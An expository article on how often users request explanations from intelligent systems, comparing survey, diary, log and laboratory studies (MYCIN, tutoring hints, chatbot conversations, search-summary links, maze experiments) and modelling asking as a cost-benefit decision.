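# How rarely users ask intelligent systems for explanations, and why

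## What an explanation on request is and how its use is counted

Many intelligent systems can explain why they produced a particular output, such as why a shop recommended a certain book or why a tutoring program offered a hint at a certain moment. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. An *explanation on request* appears only after the user takes a step to get it, by pressing a button, following a link or typing a question. An *explanation shown unasked* appears with the output without the user doing anything to get it.

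Facebook and Instagram use the request design for ads, showing an explanation only if the user asks for it. A user who taps the three dots next to an ad can reach the tool "Why am I seeing this ad?". According to Engadget's *Meta clarifies its use of AI in ad-matching*, the tool lists things the user did, on Meta's own services or elsewhere on the web, that may have led to the ad. Netflix shows the reason for a suggestion without a request. Quartz's *Netflix finally explains how its "Because you watched" recommendation tool works* describes a row of suggestions titled "Because you watched The Keepers", which its reporter found after watching that documentary series.

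*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) suggests giving typical users a button to request explanations, since they may not need one most of the time, and calls this the "wait and see" strategy. An annotation beside the output requires no action from users, but it takes up screen space and they may not notice it. Many systems combine the two. In most cases covered by the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a basic explanation appears automatically and users can request more detail. This makes requests harder to count, because a user who never opens the extra detail has still received an explanation.

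### From a debugging command to a general assumption

Explanations on request go back to MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. MYCIN reasoned with if-then rules and questioned the physician about the patient as it went. The project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces the explanations to RULE, a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The group agreed that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis later changed RULE to WHY and added a second command, HOW.

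A physician using MYCIN could type WHY to move up the program's chain of reasoning and HOW to move back down it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It has already established the organism's gram stain, its shape and its need for oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) for one family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal, the identity of the organism, and the rule that connects the two goals. Typing HOW and the number of a fact shows where that fact came from. For the gram stain, the program replies that the physician supplied it in answer to question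 11. MYCIN could answer these commands because it stored each session as a tree of goals, with a record of the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded.

MYCIN sometimes printed intermediate conclusions without a request, but its builders thought of explanation mostly as a response to a specific question. This suited the command's original user, a programmer who was debugging and already had a question in mind, but a physician halfway through a consultation may not have one. The builders recall that the need for explanation "seemed immediately intuitive" to them, and they did not formally study what physicians wanted until almost ten years later.

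Others adopted the intuition. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* that ever since MYCIN, people had assumed that every knowledge-based system (a program that reasons from a store of expert knowledge) must provide explanations, but nobody had supplied a theoretical basis for users' use of them. Dhaliwal's 1993 doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, had made a broader complaint, that there was no evidence that users used the explanations or benefited from doing so. Both works investigated the use of explanations, with the user's expertise, the type of explanation and the user's agreement with the system as possible causes. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in a position paper, *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, that XAI researchers still implicitly assume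 that users want explanations and will engage with them.

### What people say they want

MYCIN's builders took a questionnaire study as confirmation. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The highest-rated statement, with an average of 1.42, was that such systems should be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions. Portability came second, at 1.14. The physicians did not insist on perfect accuracy, giving an average of -0.45 to the statement that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis.

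The sample was receptive to computers. It combined 85 people who had signed up for a course on medical computing with 61 who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, and Teach and Shortliffe say they cannot generalise from it with certainty. Still, the groups that differed in their expectations of computers did not differ in their demands, so enthusiasts were probably not the only ones who ranked explanation highly.

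The wording is a bigger limitation. Physicians rated whether a system should be *able* to explain itself, and someone can want that ability without planning to use it. They also didn't have to weigh explanations against the time and effort of using them. The statement that a system should demand little effort from the physician scored only 0.35, but effort is easy to discount on a questionnaire, when no patient is waiting. Teach and Shortliffe's first recommendation was nevertheless to fit systems into existing practice so that they would not take up extra time.

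Newer surveys show the same pattern. In *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability*, Weber, Hußmann and Eiband (2021) built a scale from items such as "The system needs to be explained more" and gave it to 212 people. Average demand was 3.6 out of 5 for intelligent systems in daily use, such as search engines and online shops, and 4.3 for systems not yet widely available, such as self-driving cars. Demand for explanations of traditional software, including email programs and web browsers, did not differ significantly from demand for the intelligent systems in daily use. If people want web browsers explained about as much as recommendation algorithms, the scale may measure general approval of explanations more than a need that would make anyone click a "why?" button. Weber and colleagues cite an earlier series of studies by Bunt and colleagues that also measured whether people wanted explanations,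 but on particular occasions. Participants in those studies wanted them in only about 7% of instances.

Surveys can overstate how often people want explanations. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a "why-not mentality", in which people offered a particular explanation tend to accept it because accepting seems to have no downside. Open questions avoid this problem, but respondents must then imagine which explanations they might have wanted. An earlier study by members of the same group avoided both problems by putting an explainer at every point of a piece of software and logging which explanations participants requested. This method is accurate but laborious, because somebody has to write all the explanations in advance, including those nobody will open.

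### Wanting, opening, reading and changing a decision

Studies of explanation use measure four different things: whether a person wants an explanation, opens it, reads it, and changes a decision because of it. A high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the next. Questionnaires measure wanting, and log files measure opening. Measuring reading requires an eye-tracker or at least a timer, and measuring changed decisions requires a comparison with what the user would have done without the explanation.

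*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) measured several of these in one experiment. Students worked with a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems and gives hints to students it classifies as needing them. Thirty of the students who received hints could press a button, "Why was I delivered this hint?", and 24 of them did so at least once. Those 24 mostly said they would choose to have the explanations again. The six who never pressed the button did not get that questionnaire, so the approval comes only from people who had already shown interest in the explanations. When asked why they had not pressed it, the six wrote that the hint was clear without an explanation or that they had not wanted the hint.

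Eye-tracking showed more variation among the same 24 students. On average, they looked at explanation pages for 38.5 seconds per hint received, but the range was 0.65 to 140 seconds. The student at the low end had opened an explanation and read almost nothing, yet a log file would have recorded the same click for both extremes. People also give generous estimates in advance of how long they would spend on an explanation, and may overrate their patience. When *What Do End-Users Really Want?* (2022) asked how long people would spend understanding an explanation in a health app, the answers were spread evenly from one or two minutes to more than five.

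The students who opened explanations did not learn significantly more (0.49 of the possible improvement) than a control group without the button (0.45). The comparison left out the six students who never pressed the button. Because this selection had no equivalent in the control group, even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the explanations.

When a system shows explanations unasked, counting how many users open them no longer measures use. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes a redesign of a "why this hint" button in which the first page of the explanation opened automatically with the hint. The designers instead judged attention by whether a student stayed for 27 seconds. This was the median time spent on the explanations in an earlier study by students high in need for cognition (a measure of how much someone enjoys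 effortful thinking). A student who tried to close the page sooner saw a box that explained the value of reading on and asked whether they still wanted to close it.

Users do not always read the explanations they are shown, either. In the experiments behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not read them in detail. The paper also points out that measuring whether an explanation changed someone's mind can alter their behaviour. Researchers need to know what the person would have chosen without the explanation, but asking beforehand forces people to make a choice when they might otherwise never have made one. Testing afterwards whether they understood the explanation may lead them to study it more closely than usual.

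How useful people find explanations can also differ from how much the explanations improve their decisions. In Dhaliwal's experiment, 80 novices and experts made financial judgements with the help of a knowledge-based system. Greater use of explanations that came after the system's advice improved the accuracy of judgements but did not make people find the explanations more useful. Greater use of explanations that came before the advice went with higher ratings of usefulness but no gain in accuracy.

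### Two ways of counting requests

Even when researchers count only whether users open explanations, the rate depends on what they divide by. The *share of users who ask* is the fraction of users who open at least one explanation during the period studied. The *share of outputs queried* is the number of outputs whose explanation a user opened, divided by the number of outputs that had an explanation available.

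If 20 users get 10 outputs each and 8 of those users open one explanation each, 40% of users have asked for an explanation, but they have queried only 4% of the outputs (8 of 200). A company that wanted to show that users were interested in its explanations would quote the 40%, while someone who wanted to know how much of the system's output users had scrutinized at all would need the 4%.

The two shares can change independently. If one user had opened all 8 explanations, the share of users who ask would fall to 5%, while the share of outputs queried would stay at 4%. The shares also diverge over time. Suppose the same 20 users continue until each has had 100 outputs and has used the button exactly once. The share of users who ask is now 100%, and the share of outputs queried is 1%. Because one click is enough to count a person, the share of users can't fall as a study continues with the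 same people, so the figure from a study lasting an afternoon isn't comparable with one from a study lasting a year.

Some studies use another denominator. Dhaliwal measured the proportion of available *explanations* that were used, in a system that offered three types (why, how and strategic). If each output in the invented example came with three explanations, the same 8 clicks would be 8 out of 600, or 1.3%.

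The rate also depends on which users are counted. *Toward Personalized XAI* reports that participants opened explanations for 0.75 of their hints on average, but this covers only the 24 who opened at least one. Including the other six at zero lowers the average to 0.60. Both figures average each student's own rate, so a student with one hint counts as much as a student with eleven, and the result may differ from the share of all hints whose explanations were opened.

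### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

Users probably ask for explanations more often in a laboratory than with the same system in daily use, because the conditions of a study can encourage asking. In the tutoring experiment, the researchers told participants in the explanation group that explanations existed and showed them how to get one, but said that using them was optional. On Facebook, users have to tap three dots to find the corresponding tool, and some may never have done so.

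Novelty also raises the count. The students who opened explanations first did so at the first or second hint, and they received 2.6 hints on average, so curiosity that fades after a week would not have had time to fade.

Participants in a study have also set the time aside. The students spent between two and a half and three hours on the session, received $30 for it, and had no other task to do during it. People usually search the web in the middle of another task. In interviews for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024), participants said they wanted explanations for tasks that require deep engagement, or when they had "the mental capacity and time", and felt no need for them in day-to-day searches.

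Laboratory tasks, however, seldom have consequences for the participant, and the same interviews suggest that people want explanations more when something is at stake. One person would definitely want to know why a search engine showed a particular website on blood pressure, but would not much care how it had picked a cake recipe. A patient with a worrying result might therefore ask for explanations more often at home than a paid volunteer does with an invented case.

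## How often people ask

### Everyday software

People seldom want an explanation for the small suggestions that software makes every day. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied systems whose mistakes have only minor consequences for users, such as Google Suggest, which completed searches as people typed, and iTunes Genius, which recommended music. They interviewed 21 people and then had 14 keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries, the figure Weber and colleagues later cited.

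The interviews turned up two reasons people rarely asked for explanations. They could often understand a system without one, and they tended to expect that looking at one would be more trouble than it was worth. *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam, Riegel and Conati, 2020) also reports that most users had a reasonable idea of how the systems worked and only a few wanted more information. However, someone with a plausible but wrong idea may feel just as little need to ask, so low demand does not prove that users understand their software.

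The 7% is the share of diary entries in which someone wanted an explanation. People might open explanations less often than that if they often want to know something but not enough to look for it, or more often if a visible button tempts them to click when they wouldn't have recorded any interest in a diary. Keeping the diary may also have raised the number, since writing about a system makes people think about how it works. But Google's suggestions change with every letter a person types, and nobody would write an entry for each one, so 7% of entries could be a much smaller share of outputs. With only 14 diarists, one unusually curious person could also shift the average.

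Some users of a music recommender also found explanations unnecessary. In *To Explain or not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had 71 people build one playlist with an ordinary version of the recommender and another with a version that had a "Why" button beside each song. The button opened a bar chart that compared the song's energy, tempo and other attributes with the levels the user had chosen on sliders. In written comments afterwards, eight participants named the explanations as the most useful part of the system, and four said they did not need them. One of the four wrote that the reason was "pretty obvious, looking at the genres." These users had set the sliders themselves, so they already knew much of what the chart showed.

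People approve of explanations far more often than they want one on a given occasion. In examples cited by Putnam and colleagues, 86% of users liked a film recommender's explanations, and 60% appreciated those from a program that suggested ways to customise its own interface. Other users of that program thought its explanations were common sense.

### Questions to a chatbot

Chatbot users can type "why?" and don't need a button for it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, measured how often they ask in its AI Fluency Index (2026), a study of how skilfully people work with AI. It sampled 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Anthropic then used another Claude model to check each conversation for 11 user behaviours, such as clarifying a goal, verifying a fact or questioning Claude's reasoning.

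Users questioned the reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations, or about 1,550 of them. Anthropic's comparisons between two groups lead to the same figure: 8,424 conversations in which the user built on earlier exchanges to refine the work, and 1,406 in which the user did not. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the gap in questioning between these groups at 14.7 percentage points, and the index itself puts the ratio at 5.6 to 1. Together these imply rates of about 17.9% with refinement and 3.2% without, which average 15.8% when weighted by group size.

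This gap does not show that refining a request makes people more critical. A user has to send a follow-up message to question an answer, and that message may itself count as refinement. Longer conversations also give people more chances to do so.

Anthropic describes the behaviour as asking the model to explain its rationale, which is close to requesting an explanation. The 15.8% figure is a share of conversations, not answers, because the classifier recorded only whether each conversation contained the behaviour, however many answers it included. If a typical conversation contained five answers and users were equally likely to question each one, they would question only about 3.4% of answers.

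The selection of conversations also raises the rate. Anthropic screened out greetings, one-word exchanges, test messages and pure small talk, and kept only conversations with several exchanges. When its staff read 200 of the excluded chats, they found none of the 11 behaviours. The 9,830 conversations therefore exclude users who read a single answer, believe it and leave, and those users matter most to anyone worried about people accepting answers without question.

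Users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude when it produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for outputs such as code, documents and interactive tools. Artifacts appeared in 12.3% of the conversations, so the rates work out at about 13.1% with an artifact and 16.2% without, a relative fall of about a fifth. Users were also less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points) and to point out missing context (by 5.2 points). However, they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples, so they did not put less effort into the conversation as a whole.

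Anthropic suggests that the drop may occur because a polished document looks finished, or because some artifacts, such as interface designs, depend less on factual precision. Users may also test the result outside the chat by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Someone who runs a program and sees it fail has found the error without asking for an explanation, so a low rate of questioning does not always mean that users left the result unchecked.

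Anthropic also cautions that the study's users were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI, and that the sample covers one product in one week. People can doubt an answer without typing anything, which no classifier can detect. With nearly 10,000 conversations, random error is less than one percentage point either way, so who took part and what the classifier could detect matter much more than the size of the sample.

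### Links in search summaries

The AI-written summaries at the top of some Google search results link to the pages they cite, but users almost never click those links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to search results pages with a summary.

A source link provides evidence for a claim but doesn't explain why Google's system wrote that summary or chose those sources, so the 1% does not measure how often people ask for explanations. It is still useful because it records what people did at home, with their own searches, when more information was one click away.

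Pew used browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced a summary. The data showed which addresses people visited but not what was on their screens, so Pew ran the same searches again in April and compared the links it found with the next page each person had opened.

This method may undercount clicks on summary links, because some summaries will have changed between March and April. Pew also collected at most three source links from each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But it may also overcount, because Pew credited a click to the summary even when the link also appeared among the ordinary results. Even if the method had missed half of the clicks, the true rate would be only about 2%.

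The low rate may reflect how people search as much as how far they trust the summaries. People who saw a summary clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, and even without a summary they did so in only 15%. In most searches in the study, people searched again, went to another site or stopped without clicking any result. A typical summary was 67 words long, which is enough to answer many small questions. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has little reason to check the source. Users ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Some of them had presumably found what they needed, but Pew's data can't be used to distinguish them from people who gave up.

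Anthropic and Pew recorded ordinary use, but neither counted how often people open a control built to explain an output, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" or the button that reveals a chatbot's *reasoning trace* (the text that a language model produces before its answer). To calculate the share of outputs that people query, an operator would have to count both the clicks on such a control and the ads or answers that included it. For a hospital's decision aid, the log would also need the time of each decision, because an explanation that a doctor opens after choosing a treatment can't have influenced the choice.

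### Advice on a rental price

Experiments produce much higher rates, even when the explanation is optional. In *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues tested whether people would ask for reasons when advice surprised them. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 university business students played the host of an Airbnb-style short-term rental. They learned that similar units had rented for between $110 and $170, and then chose a price. A human or AI adviser recommended a different price, and the students could ask for an explanation before deciding on a final price.

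One group received advice to lower the price and another to raise it. Either change would have increased the expected revenue. Advice to charge less must have seemed especially odd to students who already expected to rent the unit at their own price, and they were significantly less likely to accept it. If surprise were enough to make people ask for an explanation, nearly everyone in that group would have asked.

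Only half of the 363 participants asked for an explanation. Each participant received one recommendation, so the share of users who asked is also the share of outputs queried. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so chance can't account for the difference between this rate and the 7% from the diaries.

Participants were less likely to ask an AI adviser for an explanation than a human one, although they were somewhat more likely to follow the AI's advice. According to Smith School of Business, the researchers suggest that people see AI as more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they could understand. Some people may therefore see no need for an explanation because they trust the AI's competence, while others may want one but not ask because they expect it to be confusing. We can't tell from the rates alone which reason was more common. Some participants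 may also have found it more natural to ask a person for reasons.

People may have asked less often because the stakes were imaginary, but real money can also discourage them from asking. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment.

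### Hints from a tutoring program

The highest rates come from the program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint problems. It tracks how each student uses its tools and gives a hint when the student's behaviour resembles that of earlier students who learned less. One hint was that the student had used the Reset button excessively and should use it less.

Before building the explanations, Putnam and colleagues ran a pilot with nine students to find out what to explain. A button on each hint opened a panel where the student could choose the kind of explanation they would have liked. The students opened the panel for 51% of their hints. Of the 44 choices they made, 21 were for why the system had given the hint, 14 were for how it had chosen the hint, 3 were for something else and 6 were for no explanation. If each opening led to one choice, the students wanted an explanation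 for about 44% of their hints. The researchers had told them that the purpose was to collect feedback on explanations, which gave them a reason to press the button whether or not they wanted an explanation.

In the finished program, 20 of the 26 students who received hints (77%) pressed the "why" button at least once. On average, students opened the explanation for two out of three hints. *Toward Personalized XAI* describes a later experiment in which 24 out of 30 students (80%) pressed the button at least once.

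The two samples probably overlap. Both studies used the same program, and in both exactly six students never pressed the button, so the 30 students may be the original 26 plus four more. If so, the agreement between 77% and 80% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The sample is also small, and 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%.

Of the six students who never pressed the button, three found the hint clear and three had no use for it. One preferred "to just skip and continue my job", and another found the hint useless and assumed the explanation would be too. The six also had fewer opportunities to press the button, receiving an average of 1.5 hints each, compared with 2.6 for the students who opened explanations. Some might have pressed it if they had received a third or fourth hint.

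Students who opened the explanation usually viewed only part of it. It had six pages, three on why the student had received the hint and three on how the program had worked it out. One "how" page showed the arithmetic that had classified the student as likely to learn less. Students viewed about three pages each time they opened the explanation, and the first two "why" pages accounted for around two thirds of all views. Nobody opened the page on how the program ranked its hints, which was deepest in the menus. Every page also had a button for students who would have liked to know more, but only one student pressed it.

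Personality may affect how far people read, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the first study, students who scored high on a type of curiosity called deprivation sensitivity (the wish to close gaps in one's knowledge because they cause tension) opened more pages. In the later analysis, this trait had no significant effect, but students with a high need for cognition spent more time looking at explanations per hint. The two studies measured reading slightly differently, but the first result may have been due to chance, since the sample was small and the effect was no longer significant after a few more students were added.

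Several things probably encouraged students to ask this program for explanations. Its hints criticised what the student had been doing, and criticism is more likely than a song recommendation to make someone ask why. The students had also signed up to learn an algorithm and had studied enough computer science to follow the material. The researchers point out that such students might be more interested than other people in how an AI system works. Still, students did not seem to need explanations before acting on the hints. In an earlier study, when the program had no explanations, 19 students followed about 73% of the hints they received.

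### Comparing the rates

These figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. If every user has the same chance *q* of asking about any one output, and each decision is independent, the share of users who have asked at least once after *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 7% and *n* is 10, that share is 52%. In practice some people ask much more than others, so the share would grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

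The different denominators do not explain the whole gap between daily use and experiments. The 30 tutoring students received 2.4 hints each on average. If they had requested explanations for 7% of their hints, about 16% of the students would have pressed the button at least once, but 80% did. In the rental experiment, each user had only one recommendation to ask about, so at the same 7% rate, 7% of users would have asked, but about half of them did.

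| Study | Setting | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults using Google for a month | Visits to pages with an AI summary in which the user clicked a source link inside it | 1% |
| Bunt and colleagues | 14 people using everyday software for two weeks | Diary entries in which the person wanted an explanation | 7% |
| Anthropic | 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude | Conversations in which the user questioned the model's reasoning | 15.8% |
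| Jenkin and colleagues | 363 students receiving surprising price advice | Participants who asked for an explanation | About half |
| Recruiting News Network, on Chan's experiment | Participants deciding on $10,000 loan requests | Decisions not to see the AI's reasons | Often; most likely when bonuses depended on repayment |
| Putnam and colleagues, pilot | 9 students using a tutoring program | Hints for which the student opened the feedback panel | 51% |
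| Putnam and colleagues, main study | 26 students using the same program | Students who opened at least one explanation | 77% |
| *Toward Personalized XAI* | 30 students using the same program | Students who opened at least one explanation | 80% |

Users rarely ask for explanations in daily use, but the rate is often close to half in experiments, and sometimes a clear majority ask. None of these studies followed the same system from the laboratory into daily use, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the setting rather than from the systems or their users.

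## The view that asking costs more than it returns

Users of everyday software rarely ask for explanations, and that need not be a problem. Most recommendations and search summaries are good enough, a bad one usually does little harm, and an explanation takes time to read whether or not it helps. Some people told Bunt and colleagues that looking at an explanation would be more trouble than it was worth. On this view, they were probably right, and most users who skip explanations are choosing sensibly.

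### A specific need and little effort

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed experiments, mainly with knowledge-based systems, and argued that people use explanations when they notice an anomaly in the output, want to learn, or lack a specific piece of knowledge needed to help solve the problem. A shopper who sees a plausible book recommendation is in none of these situations. Even a user with a question may not pursue it, because people appear not to use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended displaying explanations automatically where this would be unobtrusive, or putting them behind hypertext links.

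An experiment with a financial-analysis system supports both parts of the argument. *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) compared two versions of the system that contained the same information. One presented explanations as linear text, and the other linked to them with hypertext. The participants, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students, worked on a realistic case and thought aloud while the computer logged every explanation they requested.

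Participants' spoken comments showed that they turned to explanations when the output looked anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. These comments are more informative than a log file because they capture people's reasons for asking at the time they ask. However, talking continuously may have made participants notice oddities they would otherwise have passed over.

Effort mattered too. When hypertext made it easier to reach the "deep" explanations, which covered the financial knowledge behind the advice, both novices and professionals requested significantly more of them. A visible link also reminds people that an explanation exists, so lower effort may not be the only cause.

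The hypertext version also made participants' decisions significantly more accurate. If the extra explanations produced that gain, people using linear text had skipped some that would have helped them. Skipping those explanations may still have been the right choice if finding them would have taken more effort than the added accuracy was worth to them.

A specific need for explanations also seems to increase their use outside the laboratory. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reports on 41 people who used a working system for personal financial planning. They used more explanations when a problem required them to contribute to the solution. This increase was larger among those who had explored the explanations more fully in an earlier, guided stage, perhaps because they already knew what the explanations could offer.

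Dhaliwal found that people used the fewest explanations when they very strongly agreed or disagreed with the system. This makes sense if people ask only when the answer could change what they do, since those who fully agree see no error to look for and those who flatly disagree have already decided to reject the advice. Participants also used explanations significantly more when they came after the advice than before it, when there was nothing to question yet.

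### The decision rule

A simple rule captures the argument. Ask for an explanation if

(chance the output is wrong) × (chance the explanation reveals the error) × (loss avoided by catching it) > cost of asking.

Users expect that opening and reading an explanation will take time and effort and interrupt what they are doing. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, its explanations reveal half of the errors, and each explanation takes 20 seconds to read. The user will catch an error in 2.5% of the explanations, or one in 40, so catching one error takes 40 × 20 = 800 seconds on average. Asking saves time only if an uncaught error would lose the user more than 800 seconds (a little over 13 minutes).

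A user who believes that the system is wrong only 1% of the time expects to open 200 explanations for each error caught. Asking saves this user time only if an uncaught error wastes more than 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

Many everyday errors, such as a bad song that takes a few seconds to skip, fall below both thresholds. Someone who gives up on a film after half an hour loses 1,800 seconds, so whether to ask depends on which error rate the viewer believes. Someone who receives 100 suggestions a day and opens every explanation would spend 33 minutes on them and catch two or three errors. The loss from a wrong dose of medicine is so large that asking would be worthwhile even at an error rate far below 1%.

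Some chatbot users describe a similar calculation. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer, or when it seemed illogical. Another verified answers needed for a university essay. People may describe their habits as more consistent than they are, and these participants were describing any kind of checking, including looking things up elsewhere.

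For searches with a single, unambiguous answer, interviewees in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* expected that explanations would only clutter the page and distract them.

#### Whether an explanation would reveal the error

High stakes do not make asking worthwhile if the user can't spot an error in the explanation, because the middle term of the rule is then zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses explanations with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. It concludes that a user needs some prior knowledge to benefit from an explanation, unless the explanation directly conveys something like the probability that the output is correct. A patient who can't read an X-ray, for instance, can't tell whether a program has highlighted the right shadow.

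Knowing more does not necessarily make people more inclined to ask. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) presents a formal model in which a more knowledgeable person may expect less benefit from starting an explanation than a less knowledgeable one, if both have the same amount of knowledge in common with the explainer. Dhaliwal found that expertise influenced which types of explanation people used but not the proportion they used. In that experiment, knowledge may have both encouraged and discouraged asking, with the two effects cancelling out, or neither effect may have mattered much.

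#### Correcting an error also costs something

The simple rule assumes that a user who spots an error avoids the whole loss, but the user must still correct the error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can hand a task to an AI system and choose how carefully to check the result. In the model, a worker who detects an error redoes the task, which takes effort and may fail.

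In the running example, where the chance of error is 5%, suppose redoing the task takes 300 seconds. Asking is then worthwhile only if an uncaught error wastes more than 1,100 seconds, assuming the second attempt always succeeds. If it succeeds three times out of four, the threshold rises to about 1,470 seconds. Simple versions of the rule may therefore make asking look more worthwhile than it is.

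The model also shows that a sensible choice for the worker can be a bad one for the institution. In an example with invented values, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight that the worker does. A worker who weighs everything correctly will therefore stop checking sooner than the institution would like. Huang and colleagues get this result without assuming that the worker is lazy or biased.

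Herley (2009) made an earlier version of this argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that users are rational to choose weak passwords and ignore security warnings, because the effort of following security advice would far outweigh the direct losses it would prevent. Experts often blame laziness. If Herley's argument also applies to explanations, telling users how important they are will do little, and designers would do better to make them quicker to use.

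### Five experiments with mazes

The best experimental evidence that people weigh benefits against drawbacks in this way comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with a total of 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in pilot studies.

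In some conditions, participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error. The main measure was *overreliance*, which means following a system's output when it is wrong.

The first study varied the difficulty of the task. Of its 340 participants, half saw only suggestions and half also saw highlighted paths. Within each half, some solved easy and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares) and others solved hard ones (50 × 50). Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. In an easy maze, finding the exit takes little more work than checking the path, so the explanation saves almost no work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, and suggest that those mazes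 may not have been hard enough.

The second study made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people received the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down") beside the maze and had to trace it themselves. They overrelied more than the people who had seen the path highlighted, in both medium and hard mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation.

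The third study made errors easier to see. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where the AI had crossed a wall, and for 15 others it continued past that point in blue. None of those 15 followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people the true rate could be above zero, but people evidently do not insist on following advice they can see is wrong.

In the fourth study, 114 people each solved hard mazes at two bonus rates, 1 cent and 50 cents per correct answer. The higher bonus reduced overreliance, as the rule predicts when an error costs more.

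The fifth study, with 76 people, came closest to measuring the price of an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment to approach the amount at which the participant would value both options equally. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so 19 credits came to about 2 cents. The amounts were tiny, but people consistently valued explanations more when they saved more work.

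#### From overreliance to requests

In the first four studies, the explanation was either on the screen or absent, so participants never had to ask for it. The results show how effort and rewards affect whether people accept wrong suggestions, but not how often the same people would have pressed a button to see an explanation.

People who have to ask for an explanation must judge it before seeing it. They can tell at once that a highlighted path is easy to follow, but they can't see what is behind a closed "why?" button. The participants had practised with the explanations beforehand, so even in the fifth study, where they did choose whether to have one, they knew what they would get.

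Lower overreliance also does not prove that people used explanations more. A participant offered 50 cents could avoid a wrong suggestion by solving the maze alone, and the bonus might have encouraged that. Bonuses can also go with less interest in explanations, as in Chan's loan experiment. The simple rule can't account for that result unless the bonus also made explanations seem more demanding or less useful.

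Still, the maze studies make it less likely that people accept AI suggestions purely out of habit, since both the layout of the explanation and a 50-cent bonus made a difference. If people weigh effort against reward when an explanation is in front of them, they probably do so to some extent when deciding whether to open one.

The mazes also made explanations unusually useful, because a careful reader could detect every error by checking whether the complete path crossed a wall. Many real explanations list only the factors that most influenced an output, and they reveal fewer errors for the same reading time. If people ignored even perfect explanations when these saved too little work, they have more reason to ignore ordinary ones.

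### When the estimate of error is wrong

The rule leads to good decisions only if the user's estimate of the error rate is about right. Suppose that an uncaught error wastes 3,000 seconds, and that an explanation takes 20 seconds and reveals half of the errors. If the true error rate is 5%, an explanation saves an average of 75 seconds, more than the 20 it takes, so the user should ask. A user who believes the rate is 1% expects to save only 15 seconds and doesn't ask. This user follows the rule correctly but loses an average of 55 seconds on every output.

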